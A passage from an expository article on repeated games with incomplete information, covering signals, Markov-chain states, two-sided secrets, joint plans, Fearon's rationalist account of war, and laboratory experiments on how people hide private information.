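The excess still shrinks like 1/√n here, because she gets her information without any loss. The worst case for signals, 1/n^(1/3), can arise when she has to accept a loss to get it. Suppose she sees his row only when she plays an inferior column, which she does in a fraction f of the rounds. Her average loss per round from doing this is proportional to f. Since she learns something in only fn rounds, his excess from using the secret is proportional to 1/√(fn). Their sum is smallest when f is proportional to 1/n^(1/3), and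 both are then of that order. If the signals also depend on the state, the worst case that Renault reports shrinks slightly more slowly, on the order of (ln n/n)^(1/3).

### Disguised moves and visible losses

Noise protects the informed player only temporarily, but a move that looks exactly like another can protect him permanently. For example, the no-revelation game could have a third row that gives the same payoffs as Top but that the uninformed player always sees as Bottom. The informed player plays the new row in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. She sees Bottom in every round in both states, and he earns 5 per round forever, even though her observations contain no random error.

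Signals can also hurt the informed player. So far the players have learned their payoffs only at the end, but suppose the uninformed player sees each loss as it happens. In the no-revelation game, a loss in the Left column can occur only in state 1, and a loss in the Right column only in state 2. She can choose her column by coin toss each round until her first loss, learn the state from it, and then always play the column that gives him nothing. He earns at most 10 in the whole game, so his long-run average is 0, even if she observes his moves poorly.

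The formula gives the same answer. To keep her losses from depending on the state, he would have to play Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, and then his moves would give it away. No non-revealing play exists unless she already knows the state, so cav u is a straight line between the values at p = 0 and p = 1. For the three example games at a prior of 1/2, the long-run values are:

| | She sees nothing | She misreads some moves (e below 1/2) | She sees moves and losses |
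|---|---|---|---|
| No-revelation | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Full-revelation | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial-revelation | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

In the partial-revelation game she can find out the state by playing Left once, because her loss there depends only on the state.

### A state that changes

If the uninformed player can again see every move, but a new coin is tossed before each round and only the informed player sees the result, what she learns about one round doesn't help her in the next. He follows the state every time and averages 5 in the no-revelation game, twice his long-run average when the state is fixed.

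*The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side* (Renault, 2006) covers the cases between these extremes. The state follows a Markov chain, so the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. Both players know these odds, but only the informed player sees each new state. Renault proved that every such game with finitely many states and moves has a long-run value, and that the uninformed player has an optimal strategy. Neyman later proved that the informed player has one too, and extended the results to games in which players observe moves imperfectly.

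The proof needed another definition of non-revealing play. Using a secret amounts to revealing it when the state is fixed, but when the state changes, the informed player may disclose today's state completely without telling his opponent anything about the distant future. Only information that helps predict the state indefinitely remains relevant. In one of Renault's examples, the state switches between two of three possible states with probability 1/3 after each round, while the third state is permanent. Whether the game is in the permanent state is a lasting secret, which the informed player has to use sparingly, as he would if the state were fixed. If the game is in one of the other two states, disclosing which one hurts him for only a few rounds. A state that alternates with certainty also counts as a lasting secret, since seeing it once is enough to predict every later state.

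The theorem establishes that a value exists, but it gives no easy way to calculate it. Renault could not compute it even for the no-revelation game with a state that stays the same with probability s and otherwise switches. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, solved this game for s between 1/2 and 2/3. In the payoffs used here, its value is

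10s / (4s − 1)

The informed player's optimal plan in this range is short-sighted. In each round he earns as much as he can while keeping his opponent indifferent between her two columns, and he ignores what she will learn from his move. For example, if s = 2/3 and she has just learned that the state was 1, she assigns probability 2/3 to state 1 in the next round. He then plays Bottom in state 2 and Top half of the time in state 1, which earns him 3.33 against either column. With probability 1/3 she sees Top and learns that the state was 1, so her belief for the following round is again 2/3. Otherwise she sees Bottom, and her belief moves to 1/2. He can then follow the state exactly for one round and earn 5, after which her belief is 2/3 or 1/3. Over a long game he earns 3.33 in 60% of the rounds and 5 in the other 40%, for an average of 4.

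She can hold him to 4 without tracking a belief. After he plays Top, she plays Right with probability 4/5, and after he plays Bottom, she plays Left with probability 4/5. She only needs to remember his last move, because older moves are too out of date to be useful.

### When the state changes slowly

A slowly changing state protects him much less. To see how much, let r = 2s − 1, and suppose he moves her belief by m. As in the finite game, this gains him at most 5m once. With a fixed state it would also cost him about 10m² in every later round. Now the effect on her belief shrinks by a factor of r each round, so the cost is 10m²r² in the next round, 10m²r⁴ in the one after, and so on. These add up to 10m²r²/(1 − r²). The net gain is largest when m = (1 − r²)/(4r²), and since he can make at most one such gain per round, the value is at most

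2.5 + 5/8 × (1 − r²)/r²

The value is above 2.5 if the state changes at all, because the informed player can reveal a little, wait until that information is out of date, and reveal a little again. But if the state lasts 100 rounds on average, he can get at most 0.03 more than by hiding what he knows.

| Probability that the state stays | Average rounds between changes | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
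| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.29 |
| 0.667 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.80 |
| 0.759 | 4.1 | 3.48 |
| 0.9 | 10 | between 2.5 and 2.85 |
| 0.99 | 100 | between 2.5 and 2.53 |
| 1 | never changes | 2.5 |

Exact values are harder to find when s is above 2/3, because the uninformed player's belief depends on everything the informed player has done since he last revealed the state, which may have been any number of rounds ago. In *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, Bressaud and Quas (2014) proved that the short-sighted plan is optimal for all s from 1/2 to 0.719 and fails at about 0.733. They also tested 10,000 random values of s between 0.719 and 0.732, and the plan met a sufficient condition for optimality at every one. Hörner and colleagues found that the plan is optimal again at one isolated point, s ≈ 0.759, where the uninformed player's best reply is a rule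 with four memory states instead of two. At s = 0.9, the plan earns only about as much as hiding the state.

A changing state protects the informed player by being hard to predict, and frequent changes alone don't make it unpredictable. Hörner and colleagues show that the game has the same value for s as for 1 − s. A state that switches nine times out of ten protects him no better than one that stays the same nine times out of ten, because his opponent can reverse her prediction every other round.

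*Value of Persistent Information* (Pęski and Toikka, 2017) fully characterises when one chain is better than another for the informed player in every stage game, provided the chains eventually forget their starting point. The ranking is partial, so for some pairs of chains the answer depends on the payoffs. In their 2014 talk *Comparison of information in zero-sum stochastic games*, Pęski and Toikka explain that such comparisons are hard because two effects are difficult to separate. A more persistent state makes what the opponent has learned useful for longer, but changing the chain may also change how often each payoff table applies.

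### Disclosing again and again

With a fixed state, the informed player can make all his disclosures at the start. If the state changes, the uninformed player's belief drifts back towards the long-run odds of each state, and he may have to keep correcting it. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm for his best plan when there are two states, the rounds follow each other quickly and later payoffs count for less. The plan divides her possible beliefs into intervals. In some intervals he reveals nothing and lets her belief drift. He wants to keep her belief out of the others, so when it reaches the edge of one, he discloses just enough to hold it there until, at a random moment, it jumps to the opposite edge.

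The partial-revelation game, where u dips between its peaks at 1/4 and 3/4, shows why he would keep revealing information when the state can change. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.9. If he runs his lottery once and then plays the same row for ever, her belief drifts between the peaks, where u is lower, so he runs a new lottery every round instead. After he plays Top, she believes the state is 1 with probability 3/4, and by the next round this has drifted to 0.7. He then plays Top with probability 0.964 in state 1 and 0.75 in state 2, which returns her belief to 3/4 with probability 0.9 and moves it to 1/4 otherwise. He earns at least 4.5 in every round, the same as with a fixed state, but has to keep revealing information to do so.

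The most recent results concern how patience affects the informed player's payoff. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) studies a sender who watches a state that follows a Markov chain and sends signals to a receiver, who acts on her current belief. If the game starts at the chain's long-run probabilities, the sender's average payoff never rises as the sender becomes more patient. The proof uses an imaginary adversary who can erase the receiver's memory. Each erasure returns her belief to the long-run probabilities and restarts the game, and more frequent erasures have the same effect as less patience.

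Shaiderman extends these results to Renault's games. The condition on the starting point matters because, if the no-revelation game begins with the uninformed player knowing the state, the informed player earns nothing in the first round and more later, so he does better when later rounds count for more. Shaiderman also shows that if the effect of the chain's starting state fades over time and the chain does not run in cycles, the value approaches its limit faster than the known bound for a fixed state. If the first round has a weight of 1/10,000, the fixed-state bound on the excess over the limit is of order 0.01. With a changing state, the excess shrinks almost in proportion to the weight.

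### Two opponents who compare notes

*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) studies an informed player who plays a separate game against each of two opponents. The motivating example is a country that negotiates with two others and wants to hide the size of its arsenal from one while revealing it to the other. All three players see the moves in both games, and the informed player receives the sum of his payoffs from the two.

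In Pahl's main example, one coin toss decides the state in both the no-revelation game and the partial-revelation game, with their payoffs rescaled. With the payoffs used here, the informed player could earn 2.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second, 7 in total, if the opponents could not watch each other's games. To earn the 4.5, he runs a lottery that moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4. When the opponents can watch each other's games, the opponent in the no-revelation game also sees the lottery's result and can hold him to 1.875, which reduces his total to 6.375. That is still more than the 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 he would get by hiding the state in both games, so he should run the lottery.

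The informed player cannot guarantee more than 6.375, the concavification of the sum of the two non-revealing values, because the two opponents could play as if they were one. But each opponent cares only about her own losses, so they need not combine against him. Pahl therefore looks at equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own strategy. In this example, the informed player's total payoff can be anything from 6.375 to 7, depending on the equilibrium.

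The equilibrium with a payoff of 7 doesn't use the lottery. In the partial-revelation game, the informed player plays Top in every round in both states, so his moves reveal nothing. His opponent alternates between Right and Center, which gives him alternating payoffs of 6 and 3 in state 1 and 0 and 9 in state 2, an average of 4.5 in either state. In the no-revelation game, the players can cycle through the four pairs of moves, which gives him an average of 2.5 in either state. If he departs from this schedule, his opponents switch to Kohlberg's rule and cap his payoff in each state. If an opponent departs from it, he switches to his ordinary optimal strategy against her, and she does no better than before.

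That last threat is weaker than it looks, because to punish the opponent in the partial-revelation game he has to run the lottery. Doing so reveals information in the other game and could lower his payoff there by 0.625 per round. The equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by deviating first. It doesn't require that he would want to carry out the punishment. He can count on a payoff of 6.375, but he gets 7 only if his opponents cooperate.

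Sometimes no such arrangement exists. This happens when the partial-revelation game is replaced with one in which the informed player earns 10 if his row matches the state and loses 10 if it does not, whatever the opponent does. This game is worth 10 per round on its own, but he has to follow the state to earn it. That reveals the state to the opponent in the no-revelation game, so he earns 0 against her instead of 2.5. Pahl proves that his total is 10 in every equilibrium, so he loses the entire value of the no-revelation game. No timetable can help, because he cannot earn 10 in both states with a sequence of moves that ignores the state.

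A timetable is guaranteed to exist if the informed player's best lottery leaves at least one belief that rules out no state. The beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 meet this condition, but following the state does not, because it produces only certainty. The problem arises only if the two secrets are related. If separate coins decide the states of the two games, neither opponent learns anything useful from watching the other game, and the informed player earns the sum of the two values.

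## What changes when both sides hold secrets or share some interests?

In most of the games so far, only one player had a secret, and whatever he gained his opponent lost. At Geneva, both sides had secrets and both could gain from a treaty. When each side has a secret, a long game may not have a value. When the players share some interests, the informed player may want to tell the truth, but his opponent has to decide whether to believe him.

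### A secret on each side

Suppose he and she each toss a fair coin before play and see only their own result. The two coins together determine the payoff table. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, which Renault reports, he chooses between two rows and she chooses among four columns. His payoffs in the four columns are:

| His coin | Her coin | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
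| Heads | Tails | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tails | Heads | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be her belief that his coin shows heads, and q his belief that hers does. If neither acts on what they know, they are in effect playing the average table. Its top row is p − q times (1, −1, 1, −1), and its bottom row is 1 − p − q times (1, −1, −1, 1). Whatever the signs of the two multipliers, there is a column in which neither row pays him more than 0. He does best to play the row whose multiplier is closer to 0, so the non-revealing value is

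u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|)

He loses nothing when p = q or p = 1 − q, which means that each player is equally unsure of the other's coin. He therefore wants to reveal exactly as much as she does, and she wants to reveal either more or less than he does:

| | She reveals nothing (q = 1/2) | She reveals part (q = 1/4 or 3/4) | She reveals everything (q = 0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He reveals nothing (p = 1/2) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
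| He reveals part (p = 1/4 or 3/4) | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| He reveals everything (p = 0 or 1) | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |

If she knows his strategy, he does best by revealing part of his private information, which limits his loss to 1/4 per round. If he knows her strategy, he can match whatever she reveals and lose nothing.

Aumann and Maschler, working with Stearns, proved that in general the most he can guarantee in the long run is cav vex u, and the least she can hold him to is vex cav u. Vex, the convexification, is the counterpart of cav and gives the largest convex function that is nowhere above u. He controls her belief p, so cav applies to p, and she controls his belief q, so vex applies to q. The outer operation belongs to the player who has to commit to a strategy first, and the inner one to the player who replies. In the example, cav vex u is −1/4 and vex cav u is 0.

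He can't count on doing better by waiting until she has revealed all she is going to, because he doesn't know her odds and so can't tell how much her moves reveal. But if she knows his strategy, she can choose the moves that draw out as much about his coin as that strategy will ever reveal. The total squared movement of her belief is limited, so after some round his strategy reveals almost nothing more. She then makes her own disclosure, which he can no longer match under that strategy. He can do the same to her if he knows her strategy. Each wants to be the last to reveal, and neither can be sure of it in a game without a last round. The infinite game therefore has no value.

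### Long games that do end

A game with a fixed number of rounds still has a value when both players have secrets, and Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as the number of rounds grows. The limit f is the only function that satisfies both

f = vex max(u, f) and f = cav min(u, f)

Under these equations, he reveals something at beliefs where mutual hiding would give him less than f, and she reveals something where it would give him more. Solving the equations for the two coins gives f = −1/8 at the start, halfway between the amounts that the players can guarantee in the infinite game.

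That limit assumes that both players know the length of the game. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, studied long finite games in which the players have different information about the number of rounds, and proved that every number between the two guarantees is the value of some such game. In the two-coin example, the loss might therefore be almost 1/4 per round or almost nothing, depending on what each player knows about when play will stop.

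### Not knowing what the other believes

A value may not exist even if the informed player knows the true payoff table. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) studies a player who knows the table but is unsure of his opponent's beliefs. In the version Renault describes, chance first picks one of two priors, and only the opponent learns which. Chance then draws the payoff table from that prior, and only the informed player learns it.

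The informed player needs to know the prior because the same lottery leads the other player to different beliefs under different priors. In the partial-revelation game, the single lottery of the 3/4 plan earns him 4.5 per round when the prior is 1/2. If the prior is really 0.2, the same lottery moves her belief to 3/7 or 1/13, and he can count on only 3.15 per round, whereas hiding the state would have earned him 4.2. If she knows the prior and he doesn't, she can use that against him, but she has to avoid revealing it too soon. Sorin and Zamir show that such a game need not have a value.

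### Promises, messages and punishments

When the players' interests partly coincide, each player has separate payoffs, so a single number can no longer describe the result. Theorists look for equilibria instead, as they do in the games with two opponents.

Players who share some interests can gain by passing on information, but this doesn't make the information believable. *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1982) gives the example of someone who buys a large block of a company's shares. The buyer may know that the company has developed a profitable new product, or he may know that it hasn't and be buying only to start a rush from which he will profit.

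Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proposed a form of agreement, which they called a joint plan, to deal with this problem. The informed player first sends a message, using his opening moves as a code. The message determines which agreed course of play both players then follow forever. If either departs from it, the other switches to a punishment. The uninformed player uses Kohlberg's rule to punish the informed player.

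A joint plan is an equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- In each state, every message he is supposed to send earns him the same, and no other message earns him more.
- After each message, she expects at least as much as he could hold her to by punishing her.
- She can hold him to what the plan gives him, in every state at once.

The first condition makes the message truthful. The player who receives it can't tell a lie from an honest message, because the plan allows both, so she can't punish a lie as a departure from the plan. The agreed course of play must itself make lying unprofitable.

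### A developer and an investor

For example, suppose a developer knows whether his product works (state 1) or not (state 2), and an investor believes that it works with probability 1/4. In each round she decides whether to fund him, and he decides whether to give a demonstration. Funding is worth 2 to him in either state. She gains 2 per round from funding a working product and loses 2 from funding a failed one. A demonstration costs him 1 if the product works and 4 if he has to fake it. Their payoffs, his first, are:

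| | State 1, Fund | State 1, Decline | State 2, Fund | State 2, Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Demonstration | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |

If he reveals nothing, she would lose an average of 1 per round by funding him, so she declines and both earn 0. Suppose they instead agree that she will fund him whenever he says the product works. He will then say so whether or not it works, so she learns nothing and again declines.

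The agreement works if it also requires him to give a demonstration every second round after announcing success. If he skips one, she stops funding him for good. If the product works, he earns 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 per round. If it doesn't, he earns 2 − 4/2 = 0 by falsely claiming success, which is no more than he would get by admitting failure. She now earns 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, an average of 0.5, so the plan is at least as good as silence for both players in both states.

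In state 2 he is indifferent between honesty and lying, so the plan could also let him lie some of the time. If he claims success in a third of the cases where the product fails, her belief after the claim is 1/2, which is just enough for her to fund him. If he lied more often, she would stop funding him. Full honesty is therefore not the only equilibrium. Lying in a third of these cases leaves his payoff in each state unchanged but lowers her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.

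Sorin proved that every game of this kind with two states has an equilibrium in joint plans. Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk later extended the proof to any finite number of states, using a theorem from topology. Their result requires that the players see each other's moves. In his 2008 survey, Renault lists the case of general signals as unsolved.

### When revealing is worth more than hiding

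In a zero-sum game, the informed player gains from revealing something only where cav u is higher than u. The developer has another reason to reveal: the investor uses the information in a way that benefits him too. His gain depends on how much more a false claim costs than a true one. If funding is worth g and a demonstration costs d₁ in state 1 and d₂ in state 2, he has to give one in a fraction g/d₂ of the rounds to make lying unprofitable. In state 1 this leaves him

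g(1 − d₁/d₂)

With the numbers above, proving the truth uses up a quarter of what he gains from funding. If a demonstration cost the same in both states, proving the truth would use up all of it.

He also has to consider what she would do without the information. If her prior is 3/4 instead of 1/4, she funds him even if he says nothing. He then earns 2 per round in both states, compared with 1.5 and 0 under the honest plan, so he prefers to hide the state. She prefers the honest plan, which earns her 1.5 on average instead of 1. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one they choose.

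### Hart's characterisation

The two could settle this disagreement with a jointly controlled lottery, another idea from the disarmament reports. In the opening round, he demonstrates with probability 1/2 and she funds with probability 1/2. They follow the silent plan if he demonstrates or she funds, but not both. Otherwise they follow the honest plan. Neither can change the odds alone. Even if she always funds, he skips the demonstration half the time, so each plan still has probability 1/2. Before the lottery, he expects 1.75 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and she expects 1.25.

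Hart proved that the players need only two kinds of communication, messages and jointly controlled lotteries. Every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as a master plan in which the players exchange messages, hold lotteries, and eventually settle on a course of play that reveals nothing more. If the communication takes only finitely many rounds, those rounds don't affect the long-run average payoffs. If it goes on forever, the players insert long stretches of agreed play between the exchanges to produce the equilibrium's payoffs.

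Hart's proof tracks her belief, her expected payoff and the payoff he can expect in each state. When he sends a message, her belief changes but his expected payoffs do not, because if one message gave him a higher payoff, he would always send it. A lottery can change the payoffs but not her belief, because the players' choices in it don't depend on the state. In the example, the lottery leaves her belief at 3/4. If it selects the honest plan, his message then moves her belief to 1 or 0 and her expected payoff from 1.5 to 2 or 0. Each quantity must equal the average of its possible next values, as her belief did in the zero-sum game.

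The exchange may have no fixed limit on its length. Aumann and Hart illustrate this with a point that moves around a square, an example that Renault reproduces. Horizontal moves can be read as lotteries and vertical moves as messages. The point may stop only at (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) or (1, 1/3), and its expected position after each jump must equal its current position. From (1/3, 1/3), it jumps to (1/3, 0) or (1/3, 2/3) with equal probability. If it reaches (1/3, 0), it stops. If it reaches (1/3, 2/3), it jumps either to (0, 2/3), where it stops, or to (2/3, 2/3), where it continues in the same way around the square.

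The process stops after two steps on average, but no fixed number of steps is enough. If the number were capped, the last step would have to start midway between two stopping points on the same horizontal or vertical line, and no two stopping points share such a line. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, cites games by Françoise Forges with equilibrium payoffs that no bounded number of disclosures can approximate. No general method is known for computing all the equilibrium payoffs that Hart's theorem describes.

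### When early rounds count

The problem becomes easier if the players discount later payoffs at the same rate and each knows their own payoffs, because finitely many disclosures can then be enough. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) shows that, with two states, patient players can approximate every equilibrium payoff this way. The later paper extends this result to more states and to many games with secrets on several sides, and gives a step-by-step procedure for finding the equilibria. Both results need some room to adjust the players' payoffs.

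Without discounting, games in which players know their own payoffs are simpler still. Jonathan Shalev and Gil Koren showed that the informed player can reveal everything at the start of such a game and still obtain any equilibrium payoff. With discounting, more outcomes are possible, because an uninformed player may accept losses now if she expects a reward later in the favourable state. She loses in the other state, but her expected payoff is high enough to keep her in the game. Without discounting, early losses would have no weight, so she could wait until she knew the state and then insist on her minimum payoff.

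Both players also have to be similarly patient. *Some asymptotic results in discounted repeated games of one-sided incomplete information* shows that an informed player who is far more patient than his opponent gets essentially the same payoffs as in the undiscounted game. Even a small doubt about his type can then abruptly change the set of equilibria.

Pęski applies the theory to a union that bargains with a firm. The firm knows whether it is a normal firm or a strong one that minds a fight much less. For one choice of the model's parameter, the payoffs to the union, a normal firm and a strong firm, in that order, are:

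| | Firm Weak | Firm Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Union Weak | 2, 2, 0.2 | 0, 4, 1.3 |
| Union Tough | 4, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0.7 |

If both sides are tough, the union and both types of firm do worse than if the union gave in. Yet some equilibria begin with a long fight. In each round, a strong firm stays tough and a normal firm gives in with a small probability. The longer the firm holds out, the more the union believes that it is strong. The union keeps fighting because the firm may be about to give in. Suppose one round carries 1% of the total weight. The union then loses 0.02 per round by fighting, and a firm that gives in leaves it with almost 4 from then on. A chance of about half a percent per round that the firm gives in is therefore enough to keep the union fighting.

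### Why countries might fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would choose war over a settlement. In his example, two countries must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each, and both would do better with any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. Because war destroys value, there is always some settlement that both sides prefer if they agree on the odds.

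Private information can prevent countries from finding a peaceful settlement, but Fearon argues that a lack of information does not by itself explain war, because the countries could tell each other what they know. They must also have a reason to misrepresent it. A weak country gains by pretending to be strong if that wins concessions. A strong one may gain by hiding its strength, since an enemy that knows its plans can prepare for them.

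The $100 example can include both motives. Suppose one country has a secret war plan with probability 1/10. It wins 95% of the time with the plan and 45% without it, so its rival estimates its chance of winning at 50%. War is worth $75 to a country with the plan and $25 to one without it. If the rival makes a single final offer of $25, a country without the plan accepts, and one with it goes to war. The rival's expected payoff is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × (−15) = $66. An offer of $75 would ensure peace but leave the rival only $25, so it offers $25 and accepts a 10% risk of war.

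Announcing the plan wouldn't help, because a country without one would make the same announcement. Proving that the plan exists might help even less. If the rival could then prepare and reduce the plan's chance of success to 60%, war would be worth only $40 to the country with the plan, and the rival would offer no more than that.

Fearon finds this second problem in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about how much their own army had improved. Sharing this information might have gotten them a better settlement, but it would also have given away part of their military advantage.

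### How far the repeated-game results support Fearon

Fearon's argument that talk is not believable agrees with the truthfulness condition for joint plans. In his model, if one country reduced its demands after certain announcements, the other would make those announcements whether or not they were true. The developer's bare claim that his product works is not believable for the same reason. Fearon also discusses costly signals, such as mobilising troops, which a less determined country might be unwilling to send. The developer's demonstrations work in the same way, but without the risk of war. Fearon points out that a signal which creates a real risk of war may make war more likely overall.

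Aumann and Maschler worked out part of the logic of hiding strength almost thirty years before Fearon wrote that "the theoretical logic has not been worked out". The no-revelation game, in which the informed player keeps a secret he can't profit from, explains why enemies keep secrets. It can't explain a wasteful war, because in a zero-sum game one side's loss is always the other's gain. To explain war, a model needs both a secret that loses its value when revealed and losses from fighting that both sides would like to avoid.

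Repetition weakens the argument in other respects. Fearon accepts, in a footnote, that his result about talk changes if countries meet often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations. Shalev and Koren's result suggests the change could be large when the secret is a country's own willingness to fight, because very patient players then never need to keep it. Their result doesn't cover secret military strength, which also affects the rival's payoffs. It also gives no weight to any finite number of rounds, even a ten-year war.

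Pęski's bargaining game avoids that last problem. A costly fight can occur in it while information slowly comes out, but the game also has a peaceful equilibrium. Suppose that in 60% of rounds the firm is tough and the union gives in, and in the other 40% they swap roles. The union then earns 1.6 per round, a normal firm 2.4 and a strong firm 0.78. On their own they could secure at most 0, 0 and 0.7 respectively, so if they are patient enough, they can sustain this peace whatever the union believes about the firm's type. The firm doesn't have to reveal anything as long as the union offers both types terms that a strong firm would accept.

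The rival in the $100 example could also have bought peace by offering everyone $75, but it preferred to take the risk. In both cases private information makes conflict possible but not unavoidable. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and it compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

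The outcome changes again if the strong firm hardly minds fighting. As its payoffs approach those of a firm committed to being tough, a patient normal firm can imitate it so successfully that the union almost always gives in. In every equilibrium, the normal firm then earns close to 4 and the union close to 0. The normal firm has a strong incentive to misrepresent its type, but there is almost no fighting because the union gives up nearly everything to avoid it.

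## Do people and AI systems hide information when it pays?

In the no-revelation game, a player does best by ignoring private information that would earn him money immediately. Jacquemet and Koessler tested whether people can do this, and whether they stop when disclosure pays more.

The sessions took place in Strasbourg in June 2007. Each pair of subjects stayed together for 20 games of the same type, four each of one, two, three, four and five rounds, and nobody changed roles. After each game, both players learned the state and their payoffs. There were 33 pairs in the no-revelation game, 12 in the full-revelation game and 11 in the partial-revelation game. A control group of 23 pairs played the no-revelation game without either player knowing the state. At the end, the computer drew three of the 20 games, and each subject received one euro per point of their average score in those three.

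### What the informed players earned

The table gives the row player's average payoff per round, with the theoretical value in brackets. In the control group, the theoretical value is 2.5 at every game length.

| Rounds | No-revelation | Control group | Full-revelation | Partial-revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 (5) | 2.19 | 4.71 (5) | 5.52 (6) |
| 2 | 3.14 (3.75) | 2.50 | 4.65 (4.5) | 5.22 (4.5) |
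| 3 | 3.53 (3.33) | 2.85 | 4.40 (4.33) | 4.45 (4.5) |
| 4 | 3.09 (3.21) | 2.47 | 4.36 (4.25) | 4.60 (4.5) |
| 5 | 2.65 (3.07) | 2.10 | 4.21 (4.20) | 4.75 (4.5) |

Before the experiment, there was reason to expect that knowing the state would lower people's earnings in the longer no-revelation games. In those games, a player who can't help acting on that knowledge earns less than one who knows nothing. Economists call this inability to set knowledge aside the curse of knowledge.

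The curse did not appear, since informed players earned more than the control group at every length, by about 0.6 per round in games of two to five rounds. The evidence is weakest for five rounds, because the control group did unusually badly there. The informed players earned 2.65 in those games, and the difference between that and the theoretical 2.5 could easily be chance. It is safe to conclude that knowing the state did not harm them, but it is less certain that it still helped them in the longest games.

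These figures come from the 2011 working paper, which concluded that the value of information matched the theory "in most instances". Jacquemet and Koessler were more cautious in the abstract of their 2013 article, writing that the value "does not always coincide with the theoretical prediction". They based their support for the theory on broader patterns: information never has a negative value, it is worth less in longer games, and earnings stay between the long-run value and the one-round value. The table supports the 2013 wording better, because informed players fell clearly short of the theoretical prediction in the two-round no-revelation game and clearly exceeded it in the two-round partial-revelation game.

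### How much they gave away

Average earnings can look right even when the play behind them is wrong. Jacquemet and Koessler therefore counted how often informed players chose the favoured row, the one that pays in the true state. A player who hides the state perfectly chooses it half of the time. In the no-revelation game, the counts form a clear pattern when one sorts them by the number of rounds still to play:

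| Rounds left, counting the current one | Two-round games | Three-round games | Four-round games | Five-round games | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | | | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | | | 73% | 71% | 57% |
| 3 | | 79% | 73% | 74% | 50–57% |
| 2 | 89% | 87% | 89% | 85% | 50–57% |
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The last column follows from the optimal strategies in the paper's appendix. Its values exceed 50% before the last round only in games of four or five rounds, where a very small early disclosure is advantageous.

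People clearly understood that revealing their information hurts them more when many rounds remain. With five rounds left, they came close to hiding the state, but they stopped hiding it far too soon. With two rounds left, they played the favoured row almost 90% of the time, while the best strategy plays it only slightly more than half the time. In the control group, where the row player had no private information to reveal, the share stayed between 43% and 57%.

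They almost always used the secret when they should have. In the full-revelation game, they played the favoured row at least 94% of the time in every round, for every game length.

The partial-revelation game is harder to judge. In games of three rounds or more, the share of favoured rows before the last round ranged from 66% to 89%, reasonably close to the 75% that the single lottery would produce. But under the lottery, the player must also stay with one row for the whole game. In 264 rounds, the informed player had already moved at least twice in that game, and in 94 of those rounds he had already switched rows. Many subjects therefore used about the right amount of information on average, but did not follow the plan that makes this amount safe.

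### Why the leaks cost so little

Informed players avoided much of the loss from revealing their information because their opponents did not fully exploit it. In the first round of the two-round no-revelation game, informed players chose the favoured row 89% of the time. An opponent who knew those odds could have held them to about 2.8 per round, but they earned 3.14. Across all the longer games, informed players who had so far chosen only the favoured row still earned about 1.5 in the next round, although their moves had nearly revealed the state.

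Opponents also tended to assume that the informed player's moves reflected what he knew. In about one case in six, the informed player had so far chosen mostly the wrong row, and he then earned about 6 on average in the next round. That is a large reward for a bluff, though he had earned nothing in the rounds he spent bluffing.

In the partial-revelation game, the uninformed player should stop playing Right in the last round and bet on the state that the informed player's moves suggest. Subjects still played Right in 34% to 39% of last rounds, which helps explain why informed players did so well in the two-round version.

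In earlier work, published in 1999 and 2000, Nick Feltovich used a two-round game equivalent to the no-revelation game, mainly to compare theories of how people learn. According to Jacquemet and Koessler, his informed subjects also relied too much on their information and earned less than they could have.

People hide private information more when they have more reason to hide it. In *An Experimental Study of Information Revelation Policies in Sequential Auctions*, subjects competed for contracts in a series of auctions, each knowing only his or her own costs. A bid in the first auction could give rivals useful information for the next. Subjects were significantly more likely to bid as if they had different costs when the buyer published every bid between auctions than when the buyer published only the winning bid. Hiding the losing bids saved the buyer money only when the market was highly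 competitive, as the theory predicted. The experiment fits the Strasbourg results, but people can change their behavior in the right direction and still fall short of the best plan.

Neither set of results provides much evidence about very long contests. The Strasbourg games lasted at most five rounds, and the full-revelation and partial-revelation figures come from one session each.

### Programs that compute when to hide

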